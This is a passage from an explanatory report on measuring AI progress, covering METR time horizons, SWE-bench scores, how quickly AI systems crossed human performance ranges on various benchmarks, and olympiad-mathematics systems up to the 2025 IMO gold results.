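From Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, each model's interval overlaps with the next one's. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought much larger training runs might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 fell well short of that, and he concluded that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps.

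The faster rate is consistent with the change of slope in the ECI, but hours of human time may not measure difficulty for AI evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near the low end of the 2-to-30-minute range, so some of the speedup in 2024 may have come from models moving through it. This can't explain the pace during 2025, when the best models were already above that range.

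### What the trend implied for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 273 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting from 60 minutes and doubling every 212 days, the trend implied

60 × 2^(273 ÷ 212) = 147 minutes

The model's measured horizon was 320 minutes, 1.13 doublings above the trend. If horizons double every 212 days, the model arrived about eight months early. This estimate changes greatly with the assumed doubling time.

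| Doubling time | Period it describes | Implied horizon | Opus 4.5 compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 147 minutes | 8 months ahead |
| 131 days | 2023 to 2025 | 254 minutes | 6 weeks ahead |
| 104 days | 2024 | 370 minutes | 3 weeks behind |

METR estimated the middle row's rate with hindsight, using data that included Opus 4.5. The other two rates were available in March 2025. A forecaster using the long-run rate would have been surprised by Opus 4.5, while one using the rate from the few 2024 models would have expected slightly more. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, and its data file now lists the model at about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That reduces the model's lead over the slow trend to seven months.

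Opus 4.5 was therefore less than a year ahead of even the slowest of these trends, and the intermediate models were already ahead by most of that amount. The series looks much more like a change in slope than a sudden jump.

### Too few long tasks

The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, looked like a bigger step. It came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, while a doubling time of 131 days implied about 7.5 hours. But the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been below the trend or several doublings above it.

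The interval is so wide because a horizon depends mainly on the tasks that a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and few tasks were hard enough for Opus 4.6 to fail. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that the model solved 94% of tasks lasting between 16 minutes and about an hour, so its near-perfect score on 82 tasks of under four minutes adds almost no information. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 software tasks of more than eight hours in METR's set, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. People had completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and METR estimated how long the rest would take. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

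In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 with a new set that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets, but there is no clear sign of a slowdown yet.

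### Tidy tasks, even odds and wide intervals

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Critics object that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. The instructions are clear, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and no other people are involved. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty, scarce resources and an environment that changes while the agent works. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

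METR accepts that agents do worse on messy tasks but replies that they have improved just as fast on these as on tidier ones. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both the tidier and the messier half. This is a good defence of the trend within METR's test, but it doesn't cover messier work than the test includes. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

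The horizon also measures tasks by how long they would take a capable newcomer. When METR gave contractors real problems from its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. Agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR didn't make these extrapolations, and a constant gap would not change the growth rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026, which is more damaging. Four months is a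 short period, and staff may give harder jobs to better models, but this is the best evidence so far that the trend on tidy tasks overstates how fast horizons grow in real work.

Requiring a success rate higher than 50% makes horizons much shorter but barely changes how fast they grow. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons but doubled every 213 days, almost exactly the same rate. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5's original horizon fell from 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% to 25 minutes at 80%. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours reaches 95% reliability only on tasks of about 38 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about 7 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate, and measuring one would require many more very short tasks. It expects the trend at higher reliability to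 be similar.

The error bars are a more serious problem for anyone looking for a jump. *How to game the METR plot* argues that only 14 tasks covered the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 fell, and that developers knew the topics and could train for them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%.

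METR replies that these errors mostly affect all models together. A set of unusually easy tasks lengthens every horizon but leaves the doubling time much the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. The data are therefore good enough to establish a fast exponential trend, but not to show whether a single model is a full doubling above it.

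### Repairing real software

SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix bugs in real programs. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released it in October 2023, with 2,294 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. An agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and its fix must pass the project's tests. The best model at first, Claude 2, solved 2% of the problems.

In August 2024 OpenAI worked with the test's creators to release SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that programmers had checked for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. The table gives scores that developers reported.

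| Date | Model and software | Version | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2, shown files that a search had found | Original | 2% |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo with SWE-agent | Original | 12% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with Agentless | Verified | 33% |
| October 2024 | New Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simple tools | Verified | 49% |
| January 2025 | o1 with an agent by Weights & Biases | Verified | 65% |
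| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 with simple tools | Verified | 73% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Verified | 75% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 81% |

Better software around the model produced most of the early gains. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of the original problems when it saw a few files and had to answer at once. The same model solved 12.5% with SWE-agent, which let it open files, edit them and run tests. Much of the next apparent jump, to 33%, came from using an easier set of problems. GPT-4o, which got that score, had solved 16% of the original set.

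Later gains came more from the models. With the same simple tools, the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% and the old one 33%, but another agent had already reached 45%, so the best score rose by only four points. The largest gain between successive models came with o3. OpenAI announced a score of 72% in December 2024, when o1 scored 49% with OpenAI's own software. By the time OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, with a score of 69%, other agents had closed most of the gap. Weights & Biases had raised o1's score to 65% by running it several times on each problem and choosing the best attempt.

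Kwa and colleagues also converted SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons, which doubled about every 70 days. They think this doubling time is too short because annotators underestimated how long the easiest repairs would take. These underestimates make the weaker models look worse than they were and exaggerate the later growth.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores after examining 138 problems that its models often failed and finding serious flaws in 59% of them, including tests that rejected correct fixes. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so gains may have slowed in late 2025 partly because few fair problems were left to solve. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, presumably because the projects' public code was in their training data.

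A repair can also pass the tests without being good enough to use. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the repairs that had passed SWE-bench, because of poor code or broken project conventions. A model that scores 81% may therefore produce usable repairs for closer to 40% of the tasks.

### When steady progress makes a sudden difference

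A steady trend in task length can still change abruptly what an agent is worth. Suppose that a job takes a programmer eight hours, and that briefing an agent and checking its work takes two. If the agent fails, the programmer does the job anyway. Delegating the job then saves 8p − 2 hours on average, where p is the agent's chance of success. With a β of 1, the savings look like this:

| Agent's 50% horizon | Chance of success | Hours saved per job |
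|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11% | −1.1 |
| 2 hours | 20% | −0.4 |
| 4 hours | 33% | 0.7 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 2.0 |
| 16 hours | 67% | 3.3 |

As its horizon grows from two hours to four, the agent goes from wasting the programmer's time to saving it. At 131 days per doubling, that takes just over four months. Someone who tracked only how many programmers delegated such jobs might see almost no change for years and then a sudden rise, even though the horizon had doubled at a constant rate. The agent itself is rarely the main expense, since Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would.

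This is a concrete example of Yudkowsky's point about thresholds, but it doesn't make a sudden change in the whole economy likely. Jobs differ in length and in how hard they are to check, so agents become worthwhile for them at different times, and the total economic effect can rise smoothly. That effect would be sudden only if a great deal of valuable work became worth delegating at about the same horizon, or if one kind of work mattered far more than the rest.

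An AI that could do everything an expert can, at any length, would have an infinite time horizon, so METR expects the trend to become faster than exponential if anyone builds AGI. Cotra thinks this might happen early because long projects are easier to divide than short ones. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split up, but people routinely break month-long projects into smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage the others and make progress on projects of any size. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months.

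## How fast models passed through the human range

METR compares models with people by the length of the tasks they can finish. An older comparison uses the human range, which runs from an ordinary or novice human score on a test to the best expert score. If AI took years to cross that range, people would have time to adjust to AI of roughly human ability before facing something much stronger, but they would have almost none if it took days.

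### The argument from similar brains

The argument that AI would cross the human range very quickly builds on a diagram that Yudkowsky described in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. The diagram puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end of a long line, with the last two close together, whereas people tend to picture a line that runs only from the village idiot to Einstein. He reasoned that the two men's brains have the same parts and differ at most by small genetic adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either. He did not say there how quickly AI would get from one man's level to the other's.

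Bostrom turned this picture into a forecast. In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he imagined that AI would take many years of hard work to reach the level of a chimpanzee, take more years to reach the level of the village idiot, and then surpass the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later".

This forecast combines a claim about distance with a claim about effort. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Brundage's review of Bostrom's book, describes the claim about distance, that Einstein is probably closer in intelligence to the village idiot than to a superintelligence. Benchmark scores stop at 100%, so they can't test that claim, but they can test whether AI developers need little time to get from ordinary human performance to the best human performance.

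AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the similarity of human brains doesn't imply that AI will cross the human range quickly. Everyone carries some harmful mutations, and people may differ in ability largely because they carry different ones. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean its designer could easily have made it better. Runners' bodies are also nearly identical in design, yet the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* also calls it wrong to infer a quick crossing from similar brains.

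This reply removes a reason to expect a quick crossing but gives no reason to expect a slow one. AI Impacts accepts that differences between people are little evidence of how hard it is to improve a machine. The history of actual programs is better evidence. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) finds that history very convincing but still looks for a way to reconcile it with Yudkowsky's argument.

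### How long earlier programs took

AI Impacts collected these cases:

| Task | Part of the human range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rating of 1300 to 2800 | About 40 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to world champion | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than anyone | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below expert to expert | About 10 years |
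| Labelling images (ImageNet) | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |
| Jeopardy! (a quiz show) | Lower champion to best champion | 2–3 years |

Some of the dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* describes its data as somewhat unreliable. It starts from a program shown on television in 1956, whose strength is uncertain, and ends in 1994, when the program Chinook became champion because its opponent, Marion Tinsley, withdrew due to illness after six draws. For Go, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30 years, while an earlier AI Impacts page gave about 25 years for most of the range.

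The durations also cover different parts of the human range. The quiz program started within the range of champions, and AI Impacts guesses that crossing the full range would have taken at least a decade. Systems that detect eye disease started just below expert level but still took about ten years to close that narrow gap, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

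AI Impacts acknowledges that most of the well-documented cases are games. Its *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) adds a video game to the board games, but not a task that earns much money. These cases are strong evidence against the claim that AI generally crosses the human range in "a few moments", but much weaker evidence against a crossing of one or two years in a field with heavy investment.

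A single training run can cross the whole human range, as one did in Go. The self-taught version of AlphaGo began with random moves and, within three days, beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. People outside DeepMind did not see Go programs go from weak to superhuman in three days, because earlier programs had been filling the gap for decades. If someone found an equally effective method for general reasoning before weaker systems had filled the gap, the crossing might be as abrupt as Byrnes expects.

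### Crossings by language models

The next table shows when released systems first passed human marks on five tests. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and rates the entrants. OSWorld tests systems on everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

| Test | Lower human mark | Passed | Upper human mark | Passed | Months between |
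|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5% (crowd workers) | June 2020, GPT-3 | 89.8% (estimate for experts) | February 2024, Gemini Ultra | 44 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34% (non-experts with web access) | March 2023, GPT-4 | 69.7% (PhD holders) | September 2024, o1-preview | 18 |
| Codeforces | 50th percentile | September 2024, o1-preview | 99th percentile | April 2025, o3 | 7 |
| OSWorld | None | – | 72.4% (students) | December 2025 | Unknown |
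| RE-Bench | 0 (unimproved starting code) | By November 2024 | 1 (expert's solution) | By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro | Unknown |

The human marks vary widely in quality. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who released MMLU in 2020, took their lower mark from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small, poorly paid jobs. Guessing would have scored 25%. They based the upper mark on the 95th percentile of real exam candidates where they had such figures, and on educated guesses elsewhere. It describes a hypothetical person who is excellent at law, medicine and 55 other subjects, and no person ever achieved it. Gemini Ultra passed it only by sampling 32 answers to each question, and scored 83.7% with the usual method. Models that gave one answer to each question passed the mark by September 2024 at the latest, which lengthens the crossing to as much as 51 months.

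GPQA has better baselines. David Rein and colleagues recruited skilled people with PhDs in other fields, who typically spent more than half an hour on each question with full web access. These non-experts scored 34% on a larger set of questions but only 22% on the Diamond questions, worse than guessing, because Rein and colleagues had chosen questions that most non-experts got wrong. The Diamond questions also had to be ones on which experts agreed, which raised the original expert score to 81%. OpenAI later gave the Diamond questions to other PhD holders, who scored 69.7%. Models passed 81% by March 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84%, so the crossing took 18 or 24 months, depending on which expert score is used.

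The Codeforces percentiles compare models with thousands of people who enter programming contests, so the median entrant is much better than an ordinary programmer at this kind of problem. The 99th percentile is also well below the best. o3 had a rating of about 2,700, while the top human, Gennady Korotkevich, had passed 4,000. In September 2025, an unreleased OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals for university teams, where the best human team solved 11. On that evidence, AI went from the level of the median contestant to that of the best in about a year.

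OSWorld's human baseline comes from computer science students who didn't already know the software. There is no separate baseline for experts, so nobody can measure how long models took to cross the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes the opposite gap in other fields, where researchers tested programs only against experts. Epoch AI gives the best OSWorld score at the end of 2025 as 72.6%, a fraction of a point above the students' score. The test's creators had corrected many of the tasks by then, so the two scores don't come from quite the same test.

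On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. METR gave 61 experts eight hours for each attempt, and about a quarter of their attempts reached that level. Gemini 3 Pro's average of 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems. The comparison with people also depends on the time limit. When METR released the test, the best agents scored four times as high as people if both had two hours, but half as high if both had 32.

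These crossings fall between what Christiano and Yudkowsky expected. They took months or years, as Christiano forecast, but were much shorter than those in chess and Go, as Yudkowsky forecast. Programming comes closest to Yudkowsky's view. Chess programs took about 40 years to gain 1,500 rating points, whereas o3, released seven months after o1-preview, has a Codeforces rating 1,448 points higher. The two scales work on similar principles, though a point may not mean the same on both.

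Progress through the human range has taken much longer than the few moments Bostrom described. Yudkowsky has since accepted that he underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein. He adds that AI has so far spent less than 7% of its 75-year history covering that distance, and that it arguably didn't reach the village idiot until GPT-4o or o1.

### Why a short crossing need not be a jump

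At a steady rate of progress, the time to cross a range depends only on its width:

crossing time = width of the human range ÷ yearly rate of progress

At the ECI's recent pace, the best score would take eleven months to rise from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. If novices scored 20% and experts 80% on both tests, AI would cross the human range nearly three times as fast on ARC-AGI, even with general ability rising at the same steady rate.

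A long crossing can also contain a large jump. Chess programs gained about 37.5 rating points a year over their 40-year crossing. If one program had suddenly gained 300 points, that would have been an eight-year discontinuity, but the crossing would still have taken 32 years. The length of a crossing is therefore poor evidence for or against jumps.

Image-recognition programs crossed the human range on ImageNet quickly and at a fairly even pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that every team mislabelled at least 25% of images in 2010 and 2011, and that AlexNet cut this to 16.4% in 2012. The winning error rate then fell to about 12%, 7% and 4% in the next three years. A handful of untrained people got about a fifth of the images wrong, and one trained person about 5%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*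 (2020) reports that programs crossed that range in three years. AlexNet made the largest improvement, but three more, of 3 to 5 points each, were needed to complete the crossing.

The same check works for GPQA Diamond. GPT-4 scored 35.7% in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.4% in June 2024, a rate of about 19 points a year. The trend implied roughly 64% when OpenAI released o1-preview, which scored 73.3%:

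(73.3 − 63.7) ÷ 18.7 = 0.5 years

The model that passed the PhD holders was therefore about six months ahead of the trend. The jump in general ability at o1-mini, which OpenAI released the same day, was about the same size.

The figure is much larger for programming contests. GPT-4 had a Codeforces rating of 392, and GPT-4o had 808 fourteen months later, a gain of about 357 a year. o1-preview's 1,258 was 0.9 years ahead of that trend, and o3's 2,706 was 4.4 years ahead. Other models scored in between, with the full o1 at 1,891 in December 2024 and o3-mini at 2,073 about a month later, so the change looks more like a steeper slope than a single jump. But the new slope was nearly seven times the old one, a far bigger change than in the ECI.

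Two facts make this jump less dramatic. The old trend rests on only two models, neither of which had much training for contests, and specialised systems had already got further. In February 2022, DeepMind reported that its AlphaCode ranked just below the middle of contest entrants, and in December 2023 that AlphaCode 2 beat about 85% of them. If those systems are included, progress from the median to the 99th percentile took about three years, and o1-preview did worse than AlphaCode 2 had the year before. DeepMind didn't release either system, and each could generate up to a million candidate programs for one problem. Programming contests are thus good evidence that general-purpose models jumped in ability, but only weak evidence that computers as a whole did.

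Forecasters predicted one of the crossings. In the AI Digest survey at the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the year's best benchmark scores. Their median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, according to Epoch AI, close to the final 1.13. They expected the best OSWorld score to reach only 60%, below the students' score.

### Tests built to be just out of reach

Models passed the upper human mark on GPQA Diamond 10 months after the test's release. They took about 12 months on RE-Bench, 20 on OSWorld and 41 on MMLU. These intervals depend heavily on how researchers choose the test questions, so they are not a reliable measure of how long AI needs to master a new field.

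Researchers want a new test to show progress soon and for some time afterwards, so they make it slightly too hard for the best current models. Suppose they always choose questions on which the best model scores 10% and experts score 70%. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and progress of 14 ECI points a year, models would pass the experts after about 12 months. The time would be the same for a test from 2020 and a much harder one from 2025, as long as the rate of progress was the same.

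Humanity's Last Exam was deliberately built to be hard for current models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) presents the exam's 2,500 questions as a response to models already scoring over 90% on MMLU. The organisers tested proposed questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. In January 2025, o1 scored about 8%. By November, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 37.5%. Some of that rise was almost bound to happen, because the filter kept questions that hit the particular weaknesses of the models used for testing and removed questions those models guessed correctly.

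Benchmarks aimed above the frontier also miss the early part of a crossing. GPT-3 was already better than MMLU's crowd workers when the test appeared, and agents could already improve RE-Bench's starting code. Chess and Go don't have this bias, since people invented them centuries before computers and their rating scales run down to beginners. The bias partly explains why the older crossings took decades and the recent ones took months. It can't explain the speed on Codeforces, whose contests are also written for people. General-purpose models went from below the 5th percentile there, where GPT-4 started, to the 99th in 25 months.

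A list of passed tests leaves out the tasks on which AI is still far behind. AI Impacts' older survey included robots that handle objects, and quoted an expert's estimate that in 20 years they had come less than 1% of the way to human level. Including unfinished cases like this one would make the average time to cross the human range longer, though nobody can say by how much.

### Slow and uneven passages

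Models have been slower to catch up with people on some tests that need little knowledge than on tests written for PhD holders. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions about space, time and social situations, many of them with a trick. Nine people with ordinary school knowledge averaged 83.7%. o1-preview scored only about 42% in autumn 2024, soon after it had passed the PhD holders on GPQA Diamond. Models didn't come close to the human average until 2026, when a version of Claude Fable scored 81.9%. A gap of two points means little with a sample of nine people, and the test's creators have since crossed out their statement that people do better.

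Models' visual abilities are especially uneven. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them, but it trailed Qwen-3.8-Max, a Chinese model, in recognising colours. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, they had given eight models three attempts at each item, and 16% of the items were never solved.

On other visual questions, models have overtaken people. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgments about scenes with movement. People correctly answered 87% of questions about relative position, such as which object is closer, but only 71% of questions about whether objects were within a certain distance. GPT-6 Astra scored 94% and 86%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is approximate.

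Results like these make it hard to say when AI as a whole crossed the human range. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue against placing AI and people on a single line of intelligence, as Yudkowsky's diagram and the ECI both do. The ECI's line is defensible as a summary of test results, but a model that matches a person on it may be far ahead at mathematics and behind at counting coffee mugs.

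The coffee mugs come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. Its results show how much the date when models reach the human range depends on what counts as success. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants. The drop was smallest for the strongest models. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it reliably ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

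Suppose the human mark is 90%, a model reaches it today on single tries, and its error rate halves every year. If its errors are independent, the model will reach stricter versions of the same mark much later.

| What must happen 90% of the time | Single-try accuracy needed | Years until the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 90% | 0 |
| Four correct answers in a row | 97.4% | 1.9 |
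| Sixteen correct answers in a row | 99.3% | 3.9 |

Real delays are probably shorter, because errors cluster. A model that always fails the same few questions gets the same score when it has to answer each question correctly several times. In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text. People also make mistakes when they answer easy questions repeatedly, so a fair human score for consistency would be lower than their score for single answers.

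Like the harder tests, the exam does not use a random sample of questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and only if the failure looked absurd to a person. The 85.8% therefore overstates how often the best models fail ordinary easy questions. It is better evidence that a model can outscore people on the usual measure and still be too unreliable for work that requires every answer to be right.

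## Olympiad mathematics from AlphaGeometry to the 2025 gold medals

One false step can ruin a whole mathematical proof. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, sets six proof problems over two days, with four and a half hours for each day's three. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. A correct answer without a proof earns at most one point. About the top 8% of contestants win gold, so the score needed for gold depends on how everyone else does. According to Epoch AI, four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten years before 2025, and the other seven years required five.

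The IMO was also the subject of the only formal bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

### The terms of the bet

When Christiano and Yudkowsky first discussed the contest in November 2021, Christiano quickly judged that gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking up old problems and medal cutoffs. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* lists his final estimates as 8% for an AI winning gold at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025 and 4% for one solving the hardest problem. It lists Yudkowsky's estimate for gold as at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the hardest problem. A silver or bronze medal would earn him no credit.

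They needed a rule, fixed in advance, for which problem counted as the hardest. They used problem 6 unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases they used problem 3. Combinatorics is the mathematics of counting and arranging things, and its olympiad problems often depend more on an unusual idea than on standard technique.

Christiano spelled out the remaining terms in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, where traders gave gold a 45% chance shortly before the 2025 contest. The AI had to exist before the contest, keep to the students' time limit and submit one proof per problem. A company could not make many attempts and report the best. Only complete solutions counted, and the AI could write them in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check.

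Christiano mainly worried that a fairly traditional theorem-proving program would win gold in a year with a low cutoff. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest told him that winning gold was much easier than solving the hardest problem. In 2015, for example, a program suited to that year's geometry and algebra might have scored 35 points without coming close to solving problem 6.

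If an AI won gold, Christiano expected to raise his probability of a hard takeoff to perhaps 50%, and his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to around 40%. In his reply, Yudkowsky did not name any probability estimate of his own that a gold medal would change.

### AlphaGeometry

In January 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, which solved olympiad geometry problems almost as well as gold medallists. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's two parts. A symbolic engine applies fixed rules to the facts in a problem until it either proves the required statement or can derive no more facts. If it gets stuck, a small language model adds something to the diagram, such as a new point, and the engine runs again.

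Suppose we want to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. The engine may be unable to deduce anything from the triangle alone. Once the language model adds the midpoint of the third side, a line from that point to the opposite corner splits the figure into two matching triangles, so the two angles are equal. Such additions are hard to program because there are infinitely many to choose from.

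Trinh and colleagues trained the language model without any human proofs. They generated almost a billion random sets of starting facts, had the engine derive whatever it could, and traced each result back to the facts it depended on. About 9 million of the 100 million proofs in the training data needed a point that the result itself didn't mention, and these points served as examples of useful additions.

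They then tested AlphaGeometry and several other methods on 30 problems from past IMOs.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing full proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, the best earlier program | 10 |
| The new symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| The engine with human-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

An average gold medallist would solve about 26. Part of the rise from 10 to 25 came from a better engine, which already solved 18 with older human-written rules. The advance looks much smaller on a larger set of 231 mostly easier problems, where Wu's method solved 75%, the engine with human-written rules 92% and AlphaGeometry 99%.

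AlphaGeometry also had a narrow scope. It required problems to be written in a special geometric language that could express only about three quarters of IMO geometry problems. Geometry usually accounts for only one or two of the six problems on each IMO.

### AlphaProof and the 2024 silver medal

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof for the rest of the contest. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof's neural network, which reads what remains to be proved, suggests next steps and estimates how long the rest of the proof will be. A search program tries the most promising steps, and Lean rejects any that are invalid. The network then learns from the attempts, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games.

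This kind of training needs a huge supply of problems, and people had written relatively few in Lean. A language model therefore turned about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Even a bad translation was useful, since AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. For very hard problems, AlphaProof also trained on many variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, before solving the original.

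At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, spending two to three days on each. One was problem 6, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof did not solve the other two, both in combinatorics. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

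Even with one more point, the system would not have won the bet for Yudkowsky, because it took far too long. Problem 6 also did not count as the hardest problem. Under the rule Christiano had written two years earlier, the hardest was problem 3, which AlphaProof failed, because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Epoch AI was also unimpressed by the proof of problem 6, a long and tedious case analysis that resembled none of the organisers' seven solutions.

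AlphaProof's results on older problems contain a much larger jump. MiniF2F is a set of school competition problems in formal languages. The OpenAI system that prompted Christiano to publish the bet in February 2022 solved 36.6% of its test problems, and the best score that Hubert and colleagues list from before the 2024 IMO is 43.4%. That is a gain of about 2.8 points a year. AlphaProof solved 96.3% with two minutes of computing on one chip per problem:

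(96.3 − 43.4) ÷ 2.8 = 19 years

This is well above AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, though the figure is rough. Hubert and colleagues used a corrected version of the test, and the AlphaProof they measured may be better than the one that attempted the 2024 IMO. By the time they published in November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a system that solved 88.9%, so anyone who followed only published scores would have seen a smaller step.

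Christiano's theory also allows for this kind of jump. He wrote in 2022 that few people had ever invested in theorem proving, and he expects sudden progress when a rich laboratory enters a neglected field. AlphaProof's large gain in ability came with a large increase in resources. Its main training phase took about 80,000 chip-days, and Hubert and colleagues think training on that scale is beyond most academic groups.

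Extra computing during the test brought much smaller gains. AlphaProof solved 33% of past IMO problems outside geometry with two chip-minutes per problem and 58% with 500 chip-days per problem, 360,000 times as much computing.

### General language models reach gold

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems of that year's IMO. Both scored 35 points, the cutoff for gold. The models read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit.

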